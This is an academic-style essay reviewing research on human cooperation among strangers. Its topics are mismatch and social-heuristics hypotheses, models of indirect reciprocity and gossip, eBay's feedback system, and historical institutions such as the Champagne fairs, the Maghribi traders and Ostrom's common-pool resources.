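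Players also rewarded and punished partners less as soon as researchers made doing so five times as expensive, before they could have learned to by trial and error. It would be odd if people who track such details overlooked whether they will meet a partner again.

This evidence shows that people behave differently in the two settings, which is consistent with the 2011 model, whose agents also cooperate more when they expect to meet again. It is harder to explain why cooperation in a one-shot game stays well above zero. A defender of mismatch can say that players privately doubt the researchers' assurances. Fehr and Henrich tested this by questioning 120 people after a series of anonymous one-shot games, and 96 per cent said they had believed that they would meet new partners every time and that their identities would stay secret.

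Delton and colleagues reply that people's stated beliefs can differ from the assessments that guide their behaviour. They cite experiments in which a verbal promise of anonymity did little to reduce giving, while a procedure that made the anonymity obvious reduced it. The reply is reasonable and fits someone who says "I'll never see her again" and still feels awkward about refusing. It also makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, as Fehr and Henrich had complained, because almost any answer to a questionnaire is compatible with an unconscious doubt.

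They raise two further problems with the mismatch account. Many primates also live in small groups and meet the same unrelated companions repeatedly, yet they show nothing like strong reciprocity, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation. The account also has to explain why so many players in the same experiment are entirely selfish, even though everyone's ancestors lived with the same uncertainty.

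A better test is whether people follow the rules of a lasting relationship even when those rules lose them money. Reuben and Suetens, in *Instrumental reciprocity as an error*, designed repeated games to identify players who returned cooperation only while there was more of the game to come. A player committed to fairness would have no reason to stop at the end. The strategy also earned less money, whatever the player believed about the partner, so a player maximising money would not have used it. It was still one of the most important reasons people cooperated. In an earlier talk, *Maladaptive Reciprocal Altruism*, Suetens (2010) reported that strategies misapplied from repeated play also explained a substantial part of cooperation in anonymous play without future gains, separately from strong reciprocity. These are the most direct results in favour of mismatch, but the habit could be learned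 in ordinary life rather than evolved, and strong reciprocity could explain the rest of the cooperation.

### Is the model sound?

Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, challenge the model itself. Error management theories hold that selection favours the less harmful of two mistakes. The resulting behaviour might be called unbiased because, in the worked example, a player who knows the odds and the payoffs and wants only to earn the most would also cooperate above 1 in 18, without any distorted belief or special instinct. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, make a related point with a model and an experiment. People shift towards the less harmful mistake when one does more harm than the other in the present, which makes it hard to detect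 an additional bias inherited from the past.

The model has been called fragile because all its gains from cooperation come from partners who reciprocate, and its agents could choose only between tit-for-tat and permanent defection. Matthew Zefferman, an evolutionary researcher, reran the simulations in 2014. He found one-shot cooperation when the strategies were similar to the original ones, but not in two versions with a wider mix of strategies. He concluded that human cooperation also needs a psychology for learning norms.

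In *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, Delton and Krasnow (2014) answered that in those two versions defection was the best opening move even in a relationship certain to last, so defecting could not lose anyone a valuable relationship. They illustrated their own view with a tired traveller who refuses to share a scarce airport cab with a stranger, then finds the next day that the stranger is interviewing him for a job. They added that they had not tried to explain how reciprocity began, but had assumed that people had it and asked how uncertainty would affect it.

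This answers Zefferman fairly, but it leaves the mismatch account dependent on an assumption that later work has attacked.

### Repetition combined with rivalry

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) argue in *Super-additive cooperation* that repeated meetings cannot explain even lasting cooperation when people can choose how much to give. In their model, one player gives any part of an endowment to another, who then gives back any part of their own, and every transfer is doubled. A strategy consists of an opening gift and a rule for responding to what the partner gave last.

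Generous reciprocity evolves and persists when only simple rules are available. Problems arise when the researchers also allow what they call ambiguous reciprocity, which means giving more than one received from a stingy partner and less than one received from a generous one. For example, a player might give a fifth of the endowment after receiving nothing and four fifths after receiving everything.

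The collapse happens in stages. Players who raise each other's gifts take over the population, and soon nearly everyone gives close to the maximum. Small gifts become so rare that how strongly a player would respond to one makes almost no difference to earnings. The response rules then drift at random until some of them can be exploited. Ambiguous players spread, and then players who always give back less than they received displace them. Extending relationships from 100 rounds to 1,000 did not prevent the collapse.

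Group competition on its own did little better. It sustained cooperation only if few people moved between groups, the richer group nearly always won, and people did not take their gains to another group before the contest. Repetition and group competition together sustained much more cooperation than their separate effects added up to. Repetition produced generous groups, and competition favoured them over groups where generosity had begun to decay, even though only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies lay between groups. Players evolved to start generously with members of their own group and then give more, but to start meanly with outsiders and then give even less.

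The researchers then had people from two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, play the game once. First players gave much more to members of their own group than to outsiders. Second players tended to give back more than they had received from members of their own group and less than they had received from outsiders, as the combined model predicts.

Efferson and colleagues present this as evidence against explaining one-shot cooperation by repetition alone. But in their combined model, all games within a group are repeated, while the game in Papua New Guinea was one-shot. To apply the model to the experiment, they too must assume that people bring a strategy from lasting relationships into a single encounter. They accept that a psychology shaped by repeated interaction may be necessary for one-shot cooperation within a group, though not sufficient.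 Group rivalry would then explain how reciprocity survived, and mismatch would still help to explain why it appears where nobody can reciprocate. The experiment covers two neighbouring peoples and cannot show whether they inherited the pattern or learned it.

Experiments on group rivalry are of limited help in explaining generosity to strangers. In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, competition sharply raised contributions within groups, even when the groups changed every round. Majolo and Romero (2018), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, comment on a study in which giving a group a target to reach increased cooperation as much as giving it a rival. Both the target and the rival make contributing more worthwhile for the individual, so a self-interested player might respond to either.

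Concern for others might also have evolved without rivalry between groups. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2025) built agents that value other players' payoffs to the extent that they believe those players are cooperating in the same way. The agents outcompeted existing strategies, even though every game was new. But others could watch the one-shot games, so the model relies on reputation and does not directly explain kindness in anonymous laboratory experiments.

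### Habits from daily life

The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues proposed the social heuristics hypothesis, a version of the mismatch idea that relies on daily experience rather than on life in the Pleistocene. The hypothesis is that people learn that cooperation usually benefits them, because they deal with the same friends and colleagues again and again. They carry the habit into a laboratory game, where they may realize on reflection that cooperating won't benefit them this time. Hurried people should therefore be more generous than people with time to think.

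Other researchers instead expect the first impulse to be selfish and cooperation to take self-control. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* also argues that people must notice that an unfamiliar game resembles something familiar before they can apply a habit to it, and that this may itself take some thought. The paper found that extreme time pressure favours self-regarding choices.

Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported the predicted effect in 2012. Their participants played a public goods game in groups of four, and those who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than those who had to wait. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated one of these experiments in 21 laboratories. Among all participants, those under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who waited. In the original data, analysed the same way, those under time pressure had contributed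 8.6 points more.

The two sets of results are much more alike if participants who broke the time limits are excluded, with a gap in favour of quick decisions of about 10 points in the replication and 15 in the original. But roughly two thirds of the people told to hurry in the replication missed the deadline, and the minority who met it may already have been more generous or less careful in reading the instructions. Comparing all participants is safer because they were randomly assigned to hurry or not.

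Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, have also disagreed. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) combined 67 studies that used time pressure, distraction and other methods to encourage intuition or reflection. Intuition raised cooperation by 17.3 per cent where cooperating could not benefit the cooperator, and had no significant effect where it could, as the hypothesis predicts. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found a smaller effect, which was no longer detectable when six of the experiments were excluded. Those six had told people to rely on emotion over reason, an instruction that may hint at the answer the researchers want.

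Speed is therefore no longer good evidence that cooperation is a habit. Cooperation could still be one, since a habit can shape a slow decision as well as a quick one. Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014), in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, let players choose how much to give and varied how much good a gift did. As gifts became more valuable, fewer people gave nothing and more gave everything, but a substantial group gave exactly half throughout. Someone weighing costs and benefits should respond more to the benefit, so these players seem to be following something like the equal-division rule on Gigerenzer's list.

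A more direct test is to create a habit in one setting and see whether it carries over to another. In an experiment described in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025), 2,118 people played repeated games with a pre-programmed partner before a second phase. The odds that they cooperated were about four times as high with a tit-for-tat partner as with one that chose at random. The paper reports that experience with bots affected later interactions with people. This supports the mechanism Rand proposed, though a habit formed in a short series of games is a poor substitute for one acquired over a lifetime.

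### Pictures of eyes

Mistakes about being watched are unequal in the same way as mistakes about meeting again. Wrongly assuming that nobody can see may damage a person's reputation, while behaving well unobserved requires little sacrifice. If the mind therefore reacts to any sign of an observer, even a picture of eyes should make people more generous. Delton and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment in which stylised eyes increased giving in an anonymous game. The following year, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts reported that people in a university coffee room put nearly three times as much money into an honesty box in weeks when the picture above the price list showed eyes as in weeks when it showed flowers.

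A picture of eyes is a nearly pure false cue, since it looks like an observer but cannot observe anything. But its effect on generosity has not held up. In *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) carried out two meta-analyses, of 26 and 27 experiments, and found that eyes increased neither the amount people gave nor the chance that they gave anything.

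The results for bad behaviour are more favourable. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019) pooled 15 experiments on acts such as littering and theft, and found that pictures of eyes reduced the risk of such behaviour by about 35 per cent. However, a poster of eyes beside a bicycle rack may work by suggesting that someone is guarding the bicycles. A would-be thief who stays away would then be making a sensible guess about the present.

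## Can reputation keep people honest when a group is too large for gossip?

A real onlooker, unlike a picture of eyes, can tell other people what she saw. This makes indirect reciprocity possible, in which one person helps another because onlookers will then be more willing to help the helper. The two need never meet again, so indirect reciprocity could keep strangers honest where direct reciprocity fails. But it works only if news about people reaches those who deal with them next.

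### What a good name is worth

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave the idea its standard model. In its simplest version, players meet in random pairs, and one of them, the donor, can give up c so that the other gains b. The donor gets a good reputation if she helps and a bad one if she refuses, and she keeps it until she is next a donor. Defectors never help. Discriminators refuse players they know to have a bad reputation and help everyone else, including those whose reputation they don't know. The probability that one player knows another's reputation is q.

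Suppose everyone else is a discriminator. A donor who refuses saves c. Players are equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, so on average she will need help once before she can repair her name. The person she then meets knows about the refusal with probability q, and in that case she loses b. Refusing therefore saves c and loses qb on average, so helping pays when

q > c/b.

This is Hamilton's rule with acquaintance in place of relatedness. If the recipient gains three times what the helper gives up, q, the probability of knowing another person's record, has to exceed one in three. Someone who has heard about 60 people knows the record of 60 per cent of a village of 100, which is enough. With the same ratio, 60 records are enough only in a community of fewer than 180 people. In a town of 10,000, they cover 0.6 per cent of the population, and helping would be worthwhile only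 if the recipient gained at least 167 times what the helper gave up.

Some foragers may have known enough about each other in populations larger than that. Most Hadza adults, for example, could name a fellow Hadza from a photograph. But people can recognise a man without knowing whether he shares his meat, so the proportion who could name him is closer to an upper limit on q than to an estimate of it.

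The game also has to last long enough, because a defector starts with a good reputation and can benefit from it for a while. The average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is 3.5 in the village and 2 if everyone knows everyone's record.

Hearsay can also be wrong. If it wrongly labels a share e of cheats as good, refusing loses a person only q(1 − e)b on average, and the condition becomes q(1 − e) > c/b. In the village, reputation no longer keeps people honest once e exceeds 44 per cent. If hearsay also wrongly labels a share d of honest people as bad, people gain less from being honest, and the left side falls to q(1 − e − d).

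Nowak and Sigmund also simulated groups in which about ten people saw each act, however large the group was. Although helpers gave up only a tenth of what recipients gained, cooperative strategies fell from 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20 to 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100.

Assuming that people are paired at random makes reputation look less effective in the town than it is. People in towns deal mostly with the same neighbours, colleagues and shopkeepers, and know far more than 0.6 per cent of their records. The low figure applies to true strangers, and trusting a stranger because you have heard nothing bad about him can be a mistake. Suppose one person in ten is a cheat and people pass on only bad news. In the village, where a listener hears about any given cheat 60 per cent of the time, a person she has heard nothing about has about a 4 per cent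 chance of being a cheat. In the town the chance is still almost 10 per cent, so the absence of bad news is no longer a good reason to trust someone.

### Judging an act by its target

Cooperation in the 1998 simulations kept collapsing and recovering. Discriminators displaced defectors, then players who helped everyone spread among the discriminators, and defectors returned to exploit those players. Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, call the underlying problem the scoring dilemma. A discriminator who refuses to help a defector gets a bad reputation, because reputation depends only on whether someone helped, not on whom they refused. Players who help everyone avoid this and so do better than discriminators, until too few discriminators are left to keep defectors out.

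The remedy is to take account of whom the donor refused. As *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts, Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for rules that keep cooperation stable when people make mistakes, and found eight, now known as the leading eight. They agree on most cases:

| | Recipient has a good name | Recipient has a bad name |
|---|---|---|
| Donor helps | Good | Depends on the rule |
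| Donor refuses | Bad | Good, if the donor had a good name before |

Under all eight rules, a person can refuse to help a known cheat without losing her good name. An offender can also regain a good name by helping one person in good standing. Under stern judging, one of the stricter rules, refusing to help someone with a bad name counts as good, and helping them counts as bad.

The eight rules succeeded in a world where everyone agrees on each person's reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to a central authority that notes each person's behaviour and assigns reputations. Real people see different things. Suppose Ann saw Ben refuse to help a neighbour, so she refuses to help Ben. Carl, who once saw Ben help someone, thinks Ann has wronged a decent man and refuses to help her. People who think well of Ann now think badly of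 Carl, although they are all applying the same rule.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, found that under these conditions most of the eight rules fail to evolve and none sustains full cooperation. In one set of simulations, a third of the players followed one of the rules, a third always helped and a third never did, and observers misread one act in twenty. Players using stern judging approved of about half of the others, whether those others helped or not, so their judgements were no better than chance. Some of the other rules did much better. Players using one of them approved of 88 per cent of the players who followed the same rule and 7.5 per cent of those who never helped.

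### How much gossip agreement takes

Theorists had often assumed that gossip would produce the missing agreement. In *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023) calculated how much gossip that would take. In their model, people first form their own opinions of someone. Then, in each round of gossip, everyone asks one randomly chosen person for their opinion and adopts it.

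Asking a random person for their opinion produces agreement slowly, because it usually replaces one private opinion with another. Two people are sure to agree only once their opinions trace back through hearsay to the same observer. After T rounds among N people, disagreement falls to e^(−T/N) of its initial level, so the number of rounds needed to reach a given level of agreement grows in proportion to the population.

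*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) gives a formula for the minimum amount of gossip that stern judging requires. If the recipient of help gains three times what the helper gives up, and observers misjudge one act in fifty, each person has to ask about a fifth of the group before the next round of observation. That is about 20 people in a village of 100 and about 2,000 in a town of 10,000.

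Kawakatsu and colleagues also modelled people who consult a single shared source, where any two who consult it agree at once. If each person consults the source with probability Q, disagreement falls to 1 − Q² of its former level, and reaching the same threshold requires a Q of about 0.42, whatever the size of the town. A public record can therefore create enough agreement in a town too large for gossip, and merchant courts and trading coalitions kept strangers informed long before websites did. But everyone who consults a mistaken or biased source makes the same mistake. In the model, biased gossip could help or harm cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias.

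Conversation probably scales better than the arithmetic suggests, because people ask whoever is likely to know rather than asking at random. *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (2016) found that when players could choose their partners, bigger groups needed less gossip, with five rounds necessary in groups of 4 and only two in groups of 20. But 20 people is fewer than a typical foraging band, so the result can't be extended to a town.

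Experiments support the idea that gossip makes people behave better in small groups. In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) had people play four rounds of a public goods game. Some could send notes about the members of their group to those members' future partners, which raised contributions and earnings. Others could fine each other three points for each point they spent, which had no overall effect on contributions and reduced earnings. A later paper found that gossip promotes cooperation only when it is meant to help others (*Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*).

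### Look twice, forgive once

Michel-Mata and colleagues show that people may not need to share their judgments of others if each person observes enough of what others do. In their simplest case, an observer watches two of a person's acts and assigns that person a good reputation if at least one was good. They call this rule "look twice, forgive once".

A calculation with their error rates shows why the second look helps. Suppose people who mean to help fail 2 per cent of the time, and observers misread 2 per cent of acts. An observer who judges by one act will think badly of a reliable helper about 3.9 per cent of the time. If the observer judges by two acts and forgives one that looks bad, this falls to 0.15 per cent, while the chance that a defector passes as good rises only from 2 to 4 per cent. Requiring both acts to look good would be worse than a single look, since a reliable helper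 would get a bad name 7.7 per cent of the time.

When help was worth five times as much to the recipient as the helper gave up, a population using the tolerant rule cooperated in more than 99.8 per cent of interactions. It did so both under the simple rule of judging only acts and under stern judging with private opinions, which fails when people judge by a single act. Forgiving at random works less well because, unlike a second look, it supplies no evidence. In the simulations in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, observers who occasionally gave someone an unearned good name mostly added to the disagreement and let defectors into the population.

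Under stern judging, the tolerant rule cannot spread in a population of defectors when only a few people use it, so the model explains how cooperation lasts better than how it begins. The simulated players also usually evolved to use as few observations as they could, as long as there were at least two, even though there was no penalty for using more. So people may not use the extra information about strangers that the internet provides.

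More recent models relax other assumptions, though not all at once. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) allows errors to be common but still assumes that everyone agrees on reputations, which it calls "a strong idealization". In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents learn by trial and error whether to help and see a partner's reputation only some of the time, but the rule for assigning reputations is still fixed in advance. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), agents decide what to report about others as well as whether to help them. This matters for online ratings because the people who write them have their own interests.

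### The price of a reputation on eBay

Online rating systems are meant to imitate word of mouth among strangers, as Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) point out. On the auction site eBay, buyers usually pay before the seller sends anything, so a dishonest seller can keep both the money and the goods. After each sale, the buyer and the seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative. In the early system, a trader's score was the number of people who had left a positive rating minus the number who had left a negative one.

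Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, ran the first randomised experiment on whether sellers' feedback scores matter. An established dealer in old postcards, with a score above 2,000, sold matched pairs of lots under his own name and under seven new identities that began with no ratings. The lots in each pair were randomly assigned to the established or a new identity, and the dealer packed and posted everything himself. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1 per cent more under his established identity, which sold 63 per cent of its lots, compared with 56 per cent for the new ones.

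The estimate, based on 198 pairs, is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from just below zero to roughly 18 per cent. Most of the 15 earlier studies the paper reviews also found that reputation affected prices or sales, but in those studies, sellers with better scores might also have had better goods or clearer photographs.

Whether 8 per cent is enough to deter cheating depends on how long a seller plans to keep selling. A seller who keeps one payment and sends nothing gains about the price of the lot. If she then has to start again under a new name, she loses about 8 per cent on each later sale until her score recovers. It takes 13 sales of the same size to cancel the gain, so the score should deter a career dealer much more than someone clearing out an attic.

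In a second experiment, new sellers with one or two negative ratings did no worse than new sellers with none, although this comparison used only 35 pairs. eBay records from 1999 suggest that buyers were overlooking useful evidence. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.7 per cent of sales by those with a clean record led to a complaint or a neutral rating, compared with 2.5 per cent (only 7 sales out of 280) for those with one earlier blemish. Buyers may not have seen the complaints, since the auction page displayed the total and they had to click to find the complaints themselves.

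### Favours and revenge between raters

Sellers on eBay received a negative rating only 1 per cent of the time. That alone doesn't show that ratings were inflated, because most sales may have gone well. The order in which traders rated each other is better evidence. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, analysed about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007, when each rating became public as soon as a trader submitted it.

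About 70 per cent of traders left a rating. Both sides did so in 64 per cent of sales, compared with the 49 per cent expected if they had decided independently. Sellers also copied the ratings they received. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. When both sides complained, the seller had nearly always waited for the buyer to go first, and half of the sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own did so within about 18 hours. An unhappy buyer who could foresee this had good reason not to leave a rating. When both sides left ratings, both were positive in 98 per cent of sales.

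This kind of silence raises e, the share of cheats who appear to be good. Anyone can look up any seller, so q is 1. If help is worth three times what the helper gives up, reputation stops working when e exceeds two thirds, which happens when fewer than one in three cheated buyers complain.

The rating system thus let people apply tit-for-tat where it does damage. A returned kindness between neighbours benefits both and usually harms nobody, but one between raters misleads every later buyer, so this is a case of changed payoff. But sellers who retaliated may not have been acting on a misplaced instinct. Retaliation also discouraged future complaints and gave the buyer a reason to agree to withdraw both ratings, so a calculating seller would have retaliated too.

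Ordinary courtesy also did some good, because without it buyers would have left few ratings. Rating a stranger takes effort and mainly benefits other people, so a self-interested buyer would not bother. Resnick and colleagues think many buyers left a positive rating much as they would say thank you.

This made the problem hard to fix, since a design that removed all reciprocity might also have removed the thanks. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels compared two proposals. One would have hidden ratings so that neither trader could respond to the other's. The other, which eBay introduced in 2007, kept the old ratings and let buyers add detailed scores that sellers saw only as averages. In 2008, eBay also stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings.

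Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) used the detailed scores to test the effect of the 2008 change. Sellers could not trace these scores to individual buyers before or after the change, so a rise is unlikely to mean that buyers had become more afraid to criticise. Sellers who had been rated poorly got better scores after the change, though these were still lower than other sellers' scores. This suggests that some of them began to treat customers better once buyers could complain openly, although unusually bad scores also tend to improve by chance.

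### Forged ratings

A forger can make up praise for a bad seller or complaints about an honest one, and the two errors add up. Suppose everyone can see the ratings, but 40 per cent of cheats appear good and 30 per cent of honest sellers appear bad. If help is worth three times its cost, reputation works only when q(1 − e − d) is above one third. Either error alone would leave it above that threshold, but together they reduce it to 0.3.

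Resnick and colleagues showed in passing how easy it was to forge feedback. To prepare their second experiment, they used invented accounts with no history to buy items from their own new sellers, then left complaints that the goods were not as described. These complaints looked like any others. When eBay launched its system in 1996, any member could comment on any other, and it did not restrict ratings to people who had completed a transaction until 1999 or 2000. After that, a forged complaint cost at least the price of a purchase. The restriction did less to deter forged praise, since a seller who buys from herself gets her money back, less the site's fee.

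### What a score leaves out

Ratings restore the reach and memory that gossip loses in a large population. Resnick and colleagues note that a website can send a seller's record to millions of people at almost no cost, while word of mouth loses much of the information and gives different buyers different accounts. Because buyers all consult the same record, they avoid much of the private disagreement that undermines the leading eight. The site also keeps the count, so no one has to remember a particular sale.

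A rating score of this kind loses much of the context because it counts every complaint the same, whoever made it. A seller who rightly refuses a refund to a dishonest buyer can end up with the same mark as a cheat. Judging by acts alone has this weakness, and written comments and replies supply the missing context only to buyers who read them. Having many ratings helps more, because a buyer can then overlook one bad mark among fifty, which is a version of "look twice, forgive once".

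Ratings also make it harder for an offender to regain a good reputation. Under any of the leading eight norms, one good act towards someone in good standing restores an offender's reputation, and the Californian foragers who settled quarrels by payment then treated them as closed. On eBay before 2007, a negative rating stayed unless a court ordered its removal, the buyer had never paid, or both sides agreed to withdraw their ratings. A seller could always start from zero with a new account, but this helped cheats as much as sellers who had reformed.

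Finally, a reader can learn little from a rating about the person who gave it. A villager who hears that the miller cheats customers usually knows whether the speaker has a grudge against the miller, and can ask someone else. *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* considers this kind of cross-checking, along with social bonds, as a possible safeguard against false gossip. *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations* (Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which populations that relied mainly on public information and sorted others into friends and enemies went through cycles of cooperation, invasion by defectors and fragmentation. Stable large-scale cooperation emerged only when agents relied on their own experience or friends' advice.

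Gossip also protects the speaker, as long as the person she is talking about does not find out. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* points out that she runs a risk if he does. The early eBay system did the opposite, because the seller knew exactly who had complained, while other buyers saw only an unfamiliar username. Hiding individual ratings from sellers protects honest critics, but makes it harder for an honest seller to show that a complaint came from someone who never bought anything.

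## How did societies get strangers to cooperate at scale?

eBay's rating system is a recent example of an institution, meaning a shared set of rules with some means of enforcing them. Courts, religious obligations and marriage rules are much older. Richerson and Boyd (2001), in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, argue that large societies depend on institutions that act as "work-arounds". These rebuild, among strangers, some of the conditions in which small-group motives succeed.

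### The work-around hypothesis

Richerson and Boyd think people inherited two sets of social instincts. The older set inclines people to help relatives and those who return favours. The newer set evolved alongside culture over at least tens of thousands of years. It attaches people to a tribe whose members share a dialect or other marker of identity, and makes them willing to punish those who break its rules. Neither set prepared people for the states that began to emerge about 5,000 years ago, with their powerful rulers, great inequality and dependence on strangers for food. States therefore needed institutions that drew on the instincts that helped strangers cooperate and contained those that hindered it.

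Armies get strangers to cooperate by building a large organisation out of small ones. Even in an army of a million, a soldier can know his platoon and feel loyal to a regiment of a few thousand men with its own badge. Each officer deals mainly with a few near-equals one rank below, much as a headman deals with a band. Loyalty to a platoon or regiment can also defeat the army's purpose, as when front-line units arrange informal truces with the enemy.

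Force is another work-around, since a large society needs police to stop people from seizing what others produce. But force alone is not enough, because the rulers have to cooperate among themselves and the people they exploit tend to rebel. Richerson and Boyd think lasting states also need laws that most people regard as tolerably fair.

They test the hypothesis on the armies of the Second World War. By the estimates they use, 100 German soldiers were as effective as about 120 British or American soldiers or 200 Soviet ones, after allowing for differences in numbers, supplies and air power. They attribute this to the German army's efforts to maintain small-group ties. It recruited divisions by region, kept men who had trained together in the same unit, and expected officers to stay close to their men. The US army did not keep trainees together.

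This is weak evidence, because the armies also differed in experience, tactics and much else. Richerson and Boyd write that physical coercion by leaders was common only in the Soviet army, but German military courts had at least 15,000 German soldiers executed. The example also shows that successful cooperation isn't necessarily morally good, since these loyalties helped Germany fight a war of conquest.

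The hypothesis is easier to assess for a single institution, where one can ask which condition for cooperation it restores. In the models of reciprocity, cooperation depended on the chance of meeting the same person again or of knowing a stranger's record. Medieval merchants often had little chance of either.

### Judges who kept records

In the 12th and 13th centuries, merchants from distant cities met at fairs in Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France. A merchant who sold bad cloth and left town might never see the buyer again. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled how a private judge with no power to seize goods or imprison anyone could still keep such merchants honest. The system has five steps:

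1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a small fee, Q, to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
2. The two trade, and either can cheat.
3. A victim who paid the fee can bring a complaint, at a further cost.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages, J, and records it if he does not.
5. Traders refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment.

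Suppose that each deal is a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner, and that w is now the probability that a trader comes back to trade again. Cheating gains him c, so the damages must be at least c to deter it. They must also cover the victim's cost of complaining. A convicted cheat will pay only if the damages are no greater than the value of his future trade, which gives the condition

c ≤ J ≤ w(b − c − Q)/(1 − w).

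With the earlier values of b = 3 and c = 1, a fee of 0.2 and w = 0.9, any damages between 1 and 16.2 will work, provided that they cover the cost of a complaint. The system fails when w falls below about 0.36. The threshold for tit-for-tat was almost the same, at one third, but there w was the chance of meeting the same partner again, while here it is only the chance of trading again with anyone.

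The judge also needs much less information than a village gossip, since he only has to record unpaid judgments. Traders have a reason to pay for this information, because anyone who skips the fee loses the right to complain and becomes an easy victim. But the model requires an honest judge and traders who can't come back under a false name. False names were also a weakness of eBay's ratings.

The fairs may not have worked like this. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012), find that public institutions enforced contracts there, and that the fairs rose and declined with public authorities' policies. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes that some researchers doubt that the "law merchant" of medieval Europe was a uniform commercial code. The model still explains how a record of unpaid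 debts can replace personal acquaintance, and a ruler's official could keep such a record just as well as a private judge. But the fairs are poor evidence that long-distance trade can flourish without a state.

### The Maghribi traders

A similar dispute concerns the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the 11th century. Their letters survived in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue's store of old documents. A merchant sent goods to an agent overseas, who could easily understate the price he had received. The economist Avner Greif argued that the traders solved this problem by hiring agents only from among themselves and sharing news about their conduct. If an agent cheated one merchant, none of the others would employ him.

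Collective punishment can deter cheating when punishment by the victim alone would not. Suppose an agent earns 1 more each year by working for Maghribi merchants than he could elsewhere, and can gain 4 by cheating once. If only his victim drops him and he finds another Maghribi employer a year later, he loses 1, so cheating pays. If all the merchants shun him for ten years, he loses 10, more than he gained. The group thus makes many separate relationships work somewhat like one long one. *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?* (Klein, 2008) describes Greif's account as a perfect example of order without law.

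Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, re-examined the evidence and rejected this account. They argue that none of the cases cited for the coalition shows that it existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents. Some traders did have a network of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts informally. In his reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), Greif uses quantitative and documentary evidence to argue that the law had only a marginal role in long-distance trade. He also objects that Edwards and Ogilvie rely on legal actions unrelated to trade.

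The two sides disagree about how large a role the courts played in enforcing contracts and whether the whole group punished cheats, but they agree that informal ties played some part in enforcement. Lawsuits and shunning are also compatible, since other merchants can learn from a court case that someone has cheated. On either account, the traders did not rely on instinctive goodwill towards distant partners to keep trade honest.

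### Pastures and fishing grounds

Shared resources provide better evidence that people can enforce rules without a state in charge. A herder who adds a cow to a common pasture gets all the milk, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage from overgrazing. If all the herders add cows for this reason, they ruin the pasture, although no single cow would have done so. Economists often proposed to solve this problem of scale by dividing the land into private plots or putting it under government control.

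The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of a third solution in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In Törbel, a Swiss village, a 1517 rule forbade anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. This tied each family's use to its own hay supply, which neighbours could easily check. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about 100 fishers drew lots each September for a list of named fishing sites, then moved one site along each day so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. The system was easy to enforce because a fisher whose turn it was at a good site would notice an intruder.

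Other communities failed, and Ostrom compared them with the successes to find what the lasting arrangements had in common:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
- The rules suit local conditions, and most of the people they affect can help to change them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Punishment starts small and increases with repeated offences.
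- People have a cheap way to settle disputes.
- The government respects the users' right to organise.
- Where the system is large, small groups run the local parts and belong to larger bodies.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found the conditions well supported, though such studies can't easily establish which conditions cause success. Several of the conditions resemble those of a forager camp or a village, where people know who belongs and can see what others do. A mild first penalty also limits the damage when someone breaks a rule by mistake, much as tit-for-two-tats does.

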